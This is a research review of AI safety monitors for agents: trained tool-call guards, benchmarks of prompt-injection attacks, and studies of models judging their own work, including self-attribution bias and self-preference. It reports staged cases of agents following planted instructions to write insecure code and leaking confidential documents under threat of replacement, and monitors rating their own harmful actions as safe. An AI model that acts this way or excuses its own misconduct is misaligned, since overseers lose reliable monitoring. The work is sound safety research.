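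The reviewers' mistakes weren't independent either. Qwen3.5-27B failed to approve 10 lawful requests, and Safeguard failed to approve 179. Eight requests were in both groups, compared with about two expected by chance. The two models come from different developers, so some requests are probably just hard to judge.

### Training a model to judge single steps

The guards in AuthorizationPairs mostly take their rules from a written policy. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead trained a guard, TS-Guard, on examples of agents' actions labeled safe or unsafe. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the earlier steps with their results, and the agent's proposed next tool call. It then writes a short analysis and judges whether the request itself is harmful, whether the call stems from a planted instruction, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe.

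Training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same case, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The score is

reward = 1 − (*e*(request) + *e*(attack) + *e*(safety)) / 3

where each *e* is 1 if the answer to that question is wrong and 0 if it is right. Rewarding all three answers worked better than rewarding the safety verdict alone and produced fewer false alarms.

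Mou and colleagues built their test set by labeling individual steps from existing collections of agent runs. On steps from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, GPT-4o caught every unsafe call but also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. TS-Guard missed 10.5% of the unsafe calls and flagged about 7% of the safe ones. Many of the other guards flagged harmless calls because a planted instruction appeared in the history, even when the agent had ignored it.

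TS-Guard's biggest lead was on steps from a collection called ASB, where it reached 95% accuracy and the next best model reached 66%. Part of that lead may be because its training data included other parts of ASB. It wasn't trained on AgentDojo, so its result there is better evidence.

Mou and colleagues also compared two responses to a flagged call. With GPT-4o as the agent and no guard, 56% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded and the agent finished 27% of its legitimate tasks. When TS-Guard's warning ended the run, about 1% of attacks succeeded, but the agent finished only 21% of its tasks. When the agent instead received the guard's analysis and carried on, the attack success rate was still about 1%, and the agent finished 43% of its tasks. This supports Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to tell the agent that a call was denied and why.

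But this training doesn't carry over to every kind of harm. It covered malicious requests and planted instructions, and Wu and colleagues' tasks with destructive tools contain neither. In those tasks, TS-Guard blocked 8.8% of the harmful commands and the same share of their safe counterparts. Harm occurred in 94.1% of the dangerous tasks, more than with no check at all, for reasons that aren't clear.

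### Matched examples and balanced errors

A guard trained on ordinary examples may learn to treat certain tools as dangerous regardless of how the agent uses them. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) counters this with matched training data. Its software generates a run in which the agent takes one unsafe step, then keeps everything before that step and generates two safe continuations. In one, the agent declines the risky action, and in the other, it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. A separate run uses the same tools for a harmless purpose. The guard therefore has to learn from the action and its context, much as AuthorizationPairs forces a reviewer to use the evidence of permission.

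StepGuard has four billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Zheng and colleagues first trained it to imitate 3,000 worked examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 4,000 more. An answer with the right verdict earns half a point, plus another half if it also identifies the right type of risk. An answer with the wrong safety verdict earns nothing, whereas under TS-Guard's scoring it can still earn two thirds of the full reward.

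After the imitation stage, StepGuard was too suspicious. It judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore measured the accuracy gap between the two classes during reinforcement learning and gave more weight to whichever class was behind. Leaving aside some smoothing, the weight for that class is

weight = 1 + *λ* × (accuracy gap)

where *λ* sets the strength of the correction. Safe accuracy rose to 78.4%, while unsafe accuracy fell to 86.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 75.3% and 88.3%. The weighting thus bought about three points fewer false alarms for about two points more misses, and overall accuracy hardly changed (82.2% against 81.5%). It works mostly by moving the threshold.

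On AgentDojo, StepGuard cut the share of successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2% without reducing the number of tasks completed. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut it to 0.9%, but the agent's task completion rate was about five percentage points lower. On AgentDyn, a more varied benchmark, successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3% and completed tasks from 73.3% to 66.7%. Each check took about 0.6 seconds. The results were less favorable on AgentHarm, which includes openly harmful requests. StepGuard reduced the score for malicious behavior from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

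### Judging a step and judging a whole run

A guard that judges single steps well may judge complete runs poorly, and the reverse also happens. Zheng and colleagues compared average accuracy on two sets of single steps and three sets of complete runs.

| Model | Accuracy on single steps | Accuracy on whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 84.8% | 83.0% |
| TS-Guard | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| AgentDoG | 52.5% | 74.1% |
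| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 83.0% |

TS-Guard did better on steps and AgentDoG did better on runs. The steps and runs come from different benchmarks, and a difference in difficulty could explain a gap for any one model, but not gaps in opposite directions.

A model that reviews a finished run has the results of every action and can look for harm that occurred, but a guard that checks a tool call before it runs has to predict the call's effect. The guard also has to distinguish a risky situation from a risky action. For example, if a web page contains a planted instruction and the agent ignores it, the next call is safe. AgentDoG seems to confuse situation and action. In another of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, it caught 98.8% of unsafe examples but accepted only 26.5% of safe ones.

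StepGuard's training data was half single steps and half whole runs, which probably explains its even results. When Zheng and colleagues tested it on 100 complete, hand-checked runs from an unrelated source, it judged 82% correctly, compared with 56% for TS-Guard.

Error rates per run also differ from error rates per step. If a guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 64% of harmless runs of 20 steps. In a harmful run with several unsafe steps, the guard has several chances to catch one, so its miss rate per run can be much lower than its miss rate per step. That helps only if the steps it misses do no lasting damage. If a guard misses the deletion of the only copy of a password file but flags the next command, the run counts as caught even though the passwords are lost.

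## Why models rate their own actions more leniently within the same conversation

In most of the checks described so far, the model reviews an action in a separate context. A simpler method is to ask the agent whether its work is right in the same conversation where it did the work. Khullar and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and the research training program MATS, found that the models they tested tended to rate a patch or an action more favorably when the conversation presented it as their own. In the one dataset where tests could determine which work was correct, ratings rose most for the faulty work.

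### Layout and authorship

Khullar and colleagues compared a model's ratings of patches in a fresh context with its ratings in two other setups. In previous-turn review, the patch appears in an earlier reply. In same-turn review, the model writes and rates the patch in one reply. The scoring rubric stays the same, so the layout of the conversation is nearly all that changes.

Developers can insert any text into an assistant turn, a technique called prefilling, and the model receives it as its own earlier output. Khullar and colleagues used prefilling to vary who wrote a patch separately from which turn it appeared in. A model could rate its own patch placed in a user turn, or another model's patch placed in an assistant turn. The second case is an off-policy test, even though the patch is presented as the model's own.

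For each item they calculated

shift = rating in the conversation − rating in a fresh context

A positive shift is lenient when the rating measures correctness. When the rating measures risk, a negative shift is lenient.

### What the models had to judge

The first of the four main datasets tests correctness. It uses SWE-bench issues that an older Llama model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote a patch in one attempt and rated it, and the benchmark's tests determined whether the patch worked.

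The second dataset tests security. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the project files asking for insecure code, and kept only the patches that included it. The models then rated each patch's risk or decided whether to approve it.

The other two involve agents that use a computer. The first has 200 scenarios, half about phishing or scam emails and the rest about situations such as fake malware warnings and ordinary system notifications. The actions were fixed in advance, so the monitor had not taken any of them itself. In the second, an agent handles a company's email while facing the threat of replacement, and it can forward confidential documents to outsiders. The models rated leaks they had committed themselves.

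### Faulty patches gain the most

On the correctness data, fresh-context ratings separated passing patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in previous-turn review and 0.89 in same-turn review. In 100 random pairs of one passing and one failing patch, fresh-context ratings would put about 1 pair in the wrong order, and same-turn ratings about 11.

A loss of this size can make a fixed threshold useless, because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. In the following invented set of six patches, only the ratings of the faulty ones rise.

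| Patch | Sound? | Rating in a fresh context | Rating in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| B | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| C | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| D | No | 6 | 8 |
| E | No | 4 | 7 |
| F | No | 3 | 4 |

A rule that approves any patch rated 7 or more gives the right decision on all six patches when the ratings come from a fresh context. With ratings from the same conversation, it approves two of the three faulty patches. The miss rate rises from zero to 67%, while the AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.89.

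A stricter threshold recovers part of the loss. Requiring a score of 8 stops patch E, and requiring a 9 also stops patch D but rejects two sound patches. If all six patches had gained one point, raising the threshold by one point would have restored every original decision.

Khullar and colleagues also use a simpler measure, the average rating of failing patches minus the average rating of passing ones. In the invented example, this difference shrinks from −4 to −2, half its original size.

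### Insecure patches and leaked documents

In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the layout presented the patch as its own. That ratio would be the same whether the approval rate rose from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, so it doesn't show how many insecure patches get through. Every patch in this dataset was insecure, so the result also can't show whether the monitors became worse at telling safe code from unsafe code or just more willing to approve.

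Khullar and colleagues conclude that the bias is strongest when a model writes and rates in the same turn. The AUROC figures support this, but models approved insecure patches most often when the patch came from a previous turn, and ratings of fixed essays on ethical dilemmas also shifted more in that layout. Which layout is worse seems to depend on the task.

The most extreme cases come from the computer-use tests. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own act. Such reversals were occasional, and those in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Random noise alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result, but it could contribute, because ratings of dangerous actions start near the top of the scale and have more room to fall.

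*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports a milder example in which models that had to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky afterward than when they judged it in isolation.

Besides the layout, the computer-use comparison slightly changes how the action is presented. In the fresh context, the monitor rates an action that somebody might take, but in the conversation it rates one that has already happened. Khullar and colleagues also excluded cases in which a model denied taking the harmful action or substituted a safer one. The model may have been most sensitive to the danger in those cases, so including them could make the average shift smaller.

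### The model's own patch in the model's own turn

Khullar and colleagues tested whether the fresh-context prompt makes models rate every patch more harshly than they would in an assistant turn. They had the models rate each other's patches in both layouts. On the correctness data, the gap between layouts was largest when a model rated its own patch, and it often vanished when another model had written the patch. A generally harsher prompt should have produced the same gap in both cases.

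A second explanation would be self-preference, a tendency of models to favor their own work even when nothing in the conversation shows who wrote it. In response to the team's forum post, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment, asked whether monitors go easier on their own actions than on other models' actions. Khullar replied with a grid of correctness ratings for every pair of author and monitor. In a fresh context with no cue to authorship, the models showed minimal leniency towards their own patches. Wu concluded from the grid for previous-turn review that monitors clearly did go easier on their own actions in that setting.

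On the correctness data, then, the bias mostly needs both ingredients:

| Who wrote the patch | Patch in a user turn | Patch in an assistant turn |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor | Little leniency | Clear inflation, mostly of faulty patches |
| Another model | The standard of comparison | Weak inflation or none |

Raw averages can mislead here, because some models write better code and some are harsher judges. Wu proposed a comparison in which both differences cancel. With *s*(A, B) for the average suspicion that model A assigns to model B's actions, it compares

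[*s*(A, A) + *s*(B, B)] / 2 with [*s*(A, B) + *s*(B, A)] / 2

Suppose models A and B score their own and each other's actions, with lower scores being more lenient. A gives its own actions a 5 and B's a 7, while B gives both a 3. The average is 4 for their own actions and 5 for each other's, and each model counts once as judge and once as author in each average. Together the models are one point more lenient towards themselves, although B's scores alone seem even-handed. Khullar's reply compares the two groups of cells in the grid but doesn't report this calculation.

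### Tests that hide the problem

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of labeled actions, which they can reuse whenever the model or the prompt changes. On the correctness data, such a test would have missed the problem, because ratings of another model's patches reached an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn layouts, as high as in a fresh context.

A developer who saw that result would have good reason to pick the cheaper layout. On the test set, the ratings would look like the first column of the invented table, and a threshold of 7 would seem ideal. Once the model started reviewing its own patches, the ratings would look like the second column, but nobody would learn this from the test set.

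It isn't clear which models these AUROC figures compare. According to the figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches in the on-policy test and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the off-policy test. According to the main text, Sonnet 4 was the monitor in both. If the caption is right, the patches stayed the same and the monitor changed, so part of the gap could come from differences in how GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 judge patches. Khullar and colleagues also state that they present no same-turn results for off-policy material, but the 0.99 is such a result. The grids are better evidence because they show how the same monitor rates its own patches and other models' patches.

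The bias can still appear in off-policy tests. Ratings shifted noticeably in the 200 computer-use scenarios, even though the monitor had not chosen any of the actions. On fixed essays, Claude 3.5 Haiku's harm ratings shifted by an average of 0.74 points in its own favor, but Gemma 3's shifted by 2.42 points against itself. Seven of the ten models in the ranking were harsher on average towards essays presented as their own. These results fit poorly with the paper's statement elsewhere that shifts in a model's favor were more common on the essays.

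An on-policy evaluation takes more work because the model has to produce new actions each time, and those actions then need labels. This is manageable for code, where tests can supply the labels. It is much harder for serious misconduct, because a well-behaved agent may go through thousands of sessions without producing an example.

### Stating the author in words

Telling a monitor who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh context, describing them as the model's own, as another model's, or without naming an author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Other changes to the fresh-context wording, such as asking the monitor to judge fairly or objectively, also had little effect. Ratings shifted substantially only when a model rated a patch it had produced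 earlier in the same conversation.

Such labels also seem to have little effect on the ratings some newer Claude models give. *Section 4b*, which summarizes part of Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models rated transcripts with and without a statement that Claude had written them. The statement changed the ratings given by Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favored transcripts attributed to Claude, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

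These results are reassuring about the effect of labels, but they provide little evidence about self-attribution bias. A test that changed only the label would have found almost no bias in Khullar and colleagues' models either. A low score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model can safely review its own work in the same conversation.

### More reasoning

Khullar and colleagues also varied how much hidden reasoning Sonnet 4 could do in the code-risk task, but this had no consistent effect on the bias. In some cases the bias weakened as the reasoning grew longer, perhaps because longer reasoning made the exchange more like an off-policy test.

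In the Django study by Shen and colleagues, reviewers caught more wrong patches at higher effort, but they worked in fresh contexts with tools. Sonnet 4 had only its own reasoning, in a conversation that presented the insecure patch as its own. Reasoning might still help in other settings, since the comparison covers only one model and one dataset. But the result suggests that developers shouldn't count on a larger reasoning budget to offset the effect of presenting a patch as the reviewer's own work.

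### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related effect with a different measure. He inserted the same error either into a user's message or into the model's own output, kept everything else the same, and measured how often the model arrived at the right answer. His measure of the difference works out as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

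A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate drops when an error is in its own output instead of a user's message. A model that corrected 60 of 100 errors in a user's message but only 15 of the same errors in its own output would have a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, since the models could often correct the same error when it came from a user.

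The models had not made these errors themselves, so the result concerns the role that the conversation assigns to a text, not who actually wrote it. Khullar and colleagues would call this an off-policy test, and the effect was still large. Tsui also looked at errors that the models had made on their own, and found that the models could demonstrably have caught at least 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This lower bound is much smaller than the headline figure, which shouldn't be read as the share of mistakes that models overlook in everyday use.

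Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. Instruction-tuning examples mostly show polished answers, so models are rarely trained on text in which the assistant makes a mistake and then fixes it. To test this, he fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,306 worked examples that included mistakes and corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. The model also improved on math problems, even though more than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with math, so it had apparently learned a habit of correction rather than new facts.

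Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no further training, also reduced the blind spot, by 89.3% on average.

Tsui also studied the internal activity of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found a direction that distinguishes text in the assistant's role from text in the user's role. When he shifted the activity towards the user's role, the models corrected more of the errors in their own output, whereas a random shift of the same size generally had little effect. The direction, found using one set of problems, also worked on others. The word "Wait" also prompts corrections but barely shifted the activity along this direction, so at least two separate mechanisms can trigger a correction.

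The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning models. Tsui found that these models had a small blind spot for errors in their own output, or even a negative one, meaning they handled their own errors better than errors from elsewhere. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias persisted in reasoning models. The tasks may explain the difference. Tsui's models had to recover from a slip in a math or logic problem, which is close to what reasoning models practice in training. Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge a finished patch or an email already sent. A model could be good at correcting slips while solving a problem and still judge its completed actions too leniently.

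### Why it might happen

Khullar and colleagues show that layout and authorship change the ratings, but not why. They compare the effect to two human biases: people tend to put more resources into a failing plan if they started it, and to remember the options they chose as better than the ones they turned down. On this view, an earlier output acts as a commitment that biases later judgment. Some of their multiple-choice results fit this explanation. When models rated every option, picked one and then rated them all again, they tended to raise the rating of the one they had picked.

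They also suggest that training may contribute. Developers train models to behave as coherent agents, and a model that has learned to be consistent may keep judging its last action favorably. None of the experiments tests this. A direct test would compare versions of one model that received different amounts of this training. Tsui's fine-tuning result comes closest, since it shows that training data can change how a model handles errors attributed to it, but Tsui measured how often the model corrected errors, not how it rated them.

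One reader of the forum post saw the bias as an imitation of a human weakness, which a model could have learned from human writing. Another asked how much of the bias came from the patch appearing twice in the conversation rather than from the process that produced it. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the bias in the coding tests, because another model's patch would have appeared just as often and usually gained less.

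*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no evidence that models resist corrections to their own work, as they should if they defended whatever they had committed to. The study used 85 drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as writing everything in capitals, and a program confirmed that a small edit fixed each one. Either the model that wrote the draft or a different model then accepted or rejected the edit. The models that wrote the drafts decided within their original conversations and rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes. The other models decided in new conversations and rejected 20.4%. The difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.9 percentage points fewer rejections by the models that wrote the drafts to 2.7 points more).

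Guey and Bougault's comparison is confounded because the model in the new conversation came from a different family, and some families were far stricter than others. These models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6% of the fixes, depending on which model had written the draft. The study also used older, mid-tier models. The result still counts against the simple view that models stubbornly defend their own text. It tells us less about whether they notice flaws in that text unprompted, because a proposed edit points to the problem, while a model asked for a rating has to find it.

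Some researchers fear that a capable AI with hidden goals would recognize a copy of itself and deliberately approve the copy's misconduct. Khullar and colleagues consider this very unlikely to explain the leniency in the models they tested, but the outcome is similar because the monitor still goes easier on actions it produced. They conclude that a model shown not to be scheming may still fail to monitor itself honestly, and that a monitor letting its own actions through isn't proof of scheming.

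### Moving the action to a fresh context

The remedy is to review the action in a fresh context, with as much of the transcript as the monitor needs. Auto mode and Auto-review already work this way. Khullar and colleagues consider the failures they observed relatively easy to avoid with this approach, and its main drawback is the extra computation.

How much a fresh context improves an ordinary review is less certain. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of model-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The reviewers listed the problems they found, and Song scored the lists by F1, a single number that is high only when precision and recall are both high.

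| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, with the work only | 28.6% |
| Same session | 27.1% |
| New session, with the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session scored 1.5 points higher than a single review in the same session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Song's first version reported a significant advantage, but it was no longer significant after Song excluded one run. Most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were the model's unedited output. The new session clearly beat a second review in the same session, although the two also differed in the language of the review.

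Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, notes that the main comparison changes both the session and the information given to the reviewer, because the same-session reviewer had the original request and the new session had only the work. Lacking the request probably didn't lower the new session's score, though, since new sessions that received it scored lower than those that didn't.

This is the closest thing to a test of the remedy on a 2026 model, and it is less encouraging than Khullar and colleagues' results. But somebody other than Claude planted the errors, so if the bias is strongest for a model's own choices, they may not have triggered much of it. Listing errors also differs from giving a score, and may leave less room for leniency.

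A fresh context also can't give a reviewer an ability it lacks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each judge 2,180 implementations of requested code changes without knowing who wrote them. Half of the implementations were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the models averaged 53%. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

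Those reviewers were already working under the conditions the remedy would create. Agents had submitted the wrong implementations as finished, typically after their own tests had passed, so the easy mistakes were probably gone. Cuadron and Gupta also found that restarting an agent on its broken code didn't by itself lead to more repairs. The agents repaired far more after receiving an outside message that verification had failed.

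### Short tasks and older models

Khullar and colleagues used tasks that are much shorter than real agent sessions. A model typically produces one patch or takes one action and then rates it. They also didn't test whether the bias survives when the harness has replaced the early part of a long session with a summary. A summary might weaken the bias by removing the model's exact words, but it might also make a bad action look better than it was.

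Cases of serious misconduct were few and mostly staged. The insecure patches followed planted comments, and the leaks occurred in scenarios designed to pressure the agent. Those results may not apply to an agent that does something badly wrong on its own midway through a long job.

The models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. Khullar and colleagues count ten models but name eleven, and GPT-4o is listed but missing from the essay ranking. No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison, with layout and authorship varied separately, on models released in 2026. A team that still wants to use same-conversation review with a current model would have to run that comparison itself, on patches its agent has just written.

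## Whether models favour their own work when authorship is not shown

In a fresh context, the conversation no longer shows that the reviewer wrote the patch, but the patch's naming, comments and layout may still resemble what the reviewer would have written. Self-preference is the tendency to rate one's own output above other output of equal or better quality. Researchers usually test for it by showing a model two unsigned answers to the same question, one of them its own, and asking which is better.

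### Why a count of wins proves little

A model that picks its own answer in 80% of these comparisons would be strongly biased if the two answers were always equally good, but it could be judging flawlessly if its own answer was better 80% of the time. Early studies mostly used chat replies and summaries, which have no answer key to show which answer was better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, instead used questions with checkable answers. Their main measures count only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. In an invented example, Model A judges 50 such pairs of programs. It wrote one program in each pair, and another model wrote the other.

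| Correct program | A chooses its own | A chooses the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| The other model's | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 44 | 6 | 50 |

A chooses its own program in 88% of the pairs. A perfect judge would choose A's program in 80%, so the raw count looks only slightly too high. Chen and colleagues use two more informative measures:

legitimate share = (own answer chosen and correct) / (own answer chosen) = 38/44, or 86%

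harmful rate = (own answer chosen, other answer correct) / (other answer correct) = 6/10, or 60%

The legitimate share depends heavily on how well A writes programs. If A had been right in only 10 of the 50 pairs and had judged with the same error rates, its legitimate share would have dropped to about 28%, but its harmful rate would have stayed at 60%. The harmful rate is more useful for code approval. It resembles a miss rate, except that the judge picks between two programs instead of accepting or rejecting one.

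### Recognition, familiarity and family

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, linked self-preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by people or other models. To test whether one causes the other, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B to be better or worse at recognizing their own text. Self-preference rose and fell roughly in line with recognition.

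*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) questions this reading. A model may rate a certain style highly and therefore write in it. It would then prefer that style in any text, whoever wrote it. The fine-tuning partly answers this objection, because it changed recognition deliberately. But training a model to recognise its own text also makes it more sensitive to the features of that text, and it may then give those features more weight when it judges quality.

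Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation that doesn't need recognition at all. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token of a text, and perplexity summarizes how surprising the whole text is to it:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores than human raters did to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge found predictable, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own output is usually predictable to that model, so a general bias toward predictable text would look like self-preference. In code review, this bias could raise the score of a faulty patch written in a familiar style and lower the score of a sound patch that solves the problem in an unusual way.

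Both explanations could extend to related models, which often share training data and style. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) compared judges' scores with independent ratings of the same answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers, and those of other models in their families, higher than the independent ratings could explain. An inflated score only does harm if it changes a decision, and this method doesn't show how often that happens. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a reviewer from the same company is independent. Claude Code, for example, checks tool calls with a Claude model even when the agent is a different Claude model.

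### When the judge got the task wrong

Chen and colleagues had 11 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge their own answers against those of seven other models. The questions covered mathematics, factual knowledge and short Python programs. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code. Stronger models also chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time.

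Judges did much worse when their own answer was wrong and the other one was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of those cases in mathematics and 73% in factual knowledge. On code, the largest models did so in roughly 50% to 75% of cases.

Chen and colleagues conclude that harmful self-preference persists particularly where the judge performs poorly at the task. This is partly true by definition, since a model can only prefer its own wrong answer if it gave one. The result is still informative because the judge rarely detected its error even when a correct answer was right next to it. A model that misinterprets a problem when answering it will often misinterpret it again when judging.

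This is a serious limitation for code approval, because review matters most when the agent has made a mistake. If an agent's model has not learned that a function accepts only text, the agent will leave out the conversion, as happened in 25 Django patches, and a second copy of the same model may not detect the omission. Chen and colleagues recommend testing how well a model does a kind of task before relying on it to judge such work.

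Their finding that stronger models have higher harmful rates is harder to interpret. A strong model fails mostly on difficult questions, so its harmful rate is measured on harder comparisons than a weak model's.

### Why reasoning can help here

Chen and colleagues also varied how much the judge reasoned before its verdict. Some judges answered immediately, others reasoned step by step first, and a third group consisted of models trained to produce long chains of reasoning. The harmful rate fell as reasoning increased. The relative improvement was larger for mathematics and code than for facts, which makes sense, because a judge can rework a calculation or trace a program but can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. (The long-reasoning judges had also received different training, so the amount of reasoning wasn't the only difference.)

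Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning had no consistent effect on self-attribution bias. The two findings are compatible because the judges faced different problems. Chen and colleagues' judges compared two anonymous answers in a separate prompt, and reasoning gave them a chance to work things out that they lacked when they answered immediately. Khullar and colleagues' model had no better patch for comparison, and the cue to authorship was still present throughout its extra reasoning.

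For code approval, extra reasoning is therefore worth trying once the review takes place in a fresh context.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

The harmful rate is also flawed, because a judge that can't tell which of two answers is right may choose more or less at random. It would then pick its own wrong answer about half the time without favoring it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this in January. For each question the judge had got wrong, they looked for another model's wrong answer to the same question. They then ran the comparison again with that answer in place of the judge's own, against the same better answer. The judge had written neither of the two, so its votes showed how often it would go wrong on that question anyway. Self-preference is what remains after subtraction:

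excess = *P*(vote for own wrong answer) − *P*(vote for another model's wrong answer)

In the invented example, A chose its own wrong program in 6 of 10 pairs. If it also chose a third model's wrong program in 5 of those 10, A's trouble with the questions would account for 50 of the 60 percentage points that had looked like self-preference, leaving an excess of 10.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', for a total of 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The results of about half the experiments lost statistical significance. Roytburg and colleagues report that 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers, but the figure in their main table is 21 of 54, or 39%.

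The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, and it matches the average over the 50 experiments that didn't involve news summaries. An experiment in which the excess turned negative counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Capping each of the 50 reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on including values above 100%.

Roytburg and colleagues also measured how unsure the judges were. If *p* is the probability of voting for one answer, the entropy of the vote is

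*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when the judge is evenly split, about 0.47 when *p* is 90%, and 0 when the judge is certain. On questions a judge had got wrong, its average entropy when judging its own answers correlated strongly with its average entropy when judging another model's (0.85). Judges that were unsure about their own wrong answers tended to be just as unsure about other models' wrong answers.

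The replacement answers may have been wrong in different ways from the judge's. A more obviously wrong replacement would attract fewer votes and make the excess too large, while a subtler one would make it too small. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent results with wider margins of error.

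However, the control may remove more than uncertainty. A judge that confidently shares another model's misunderstanding will vote for that model's wrong answer as readily as for its own. The control subtracts this error too, since the error doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

### What survives the control

Some self-preference remains, including on code. Seven of the 11 judges still showed a statistically significant excess of self-preference on the Python programs, ranging from 1.0 to 10.3 percentage points. The table shows five of the 11 judges.

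| Judge | Vote for own wrong program | Excess over another model's wrong program (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 8.4 |

The control changes which models look most biased. Qwen2.5-3B had the highest raw rate of the 11 models but no excess, so it seems to have been mostly guessing. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw rates and the largest excess. These figures are based on 45 to 147 wrong programs per judge, and the models date from 2024.

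The excess was larger on factual questions, where it reached 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B. It was negative on news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own weaker summary than for another model's. Panickssery and colleagues had used the same two collections of news articles to link self-preference to self-recognition, so the recognition theory has lost some of its original support.

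Roytburg and colleagues also retested the effect of reasoning and found that it reduced the excess in some cases. But Qwen models seemed to show more self-preference when they reasoned first, as did the judges overall on factual questions. Reasoning may therefore have helped Chen and colleagues' judges mainly by making them more accurate in general. That would be just as useful to a team that approves code, since a merged bug does the same harm whatever led the reviewer to miss it.

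For the same reason, the control makes self-review look less biased but no more reliable. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong programs 38.7% of its vote, and the excess implies that it gave other models' wrong programs about 30%. If it reviewed only other models' code, about three quarters of this error would remain. Another reviewer might do better or might make the same mistakes, but the control can't show which because it changes only the author.

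### A taste for documented code

*Style, Not Self* (2026) tested more recent models on short Python tasks. Each pair of programs was judged by the two models that wrote it and by a neutral model. GPT-5 chose its own programs over DeepSeek's about 71% of the time, but DeepSeek and the neutral model chose GPT-5's programs about as often, so the result is not evidence of self-preference.

Claude's apparent self-preference was largely a preference for docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function. When only one of the two programs had a docstring, Claude chose that program 84% of the time. It still did so 76% of the time when comparing Gemini's programs with DeepSeek's, neither of which it had written. Claude didn't prefer its own programs over Gemini's, which also have docstrings. After the researchers normalized the code to remove such surface features, no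 model showed a significant preference for its own work.

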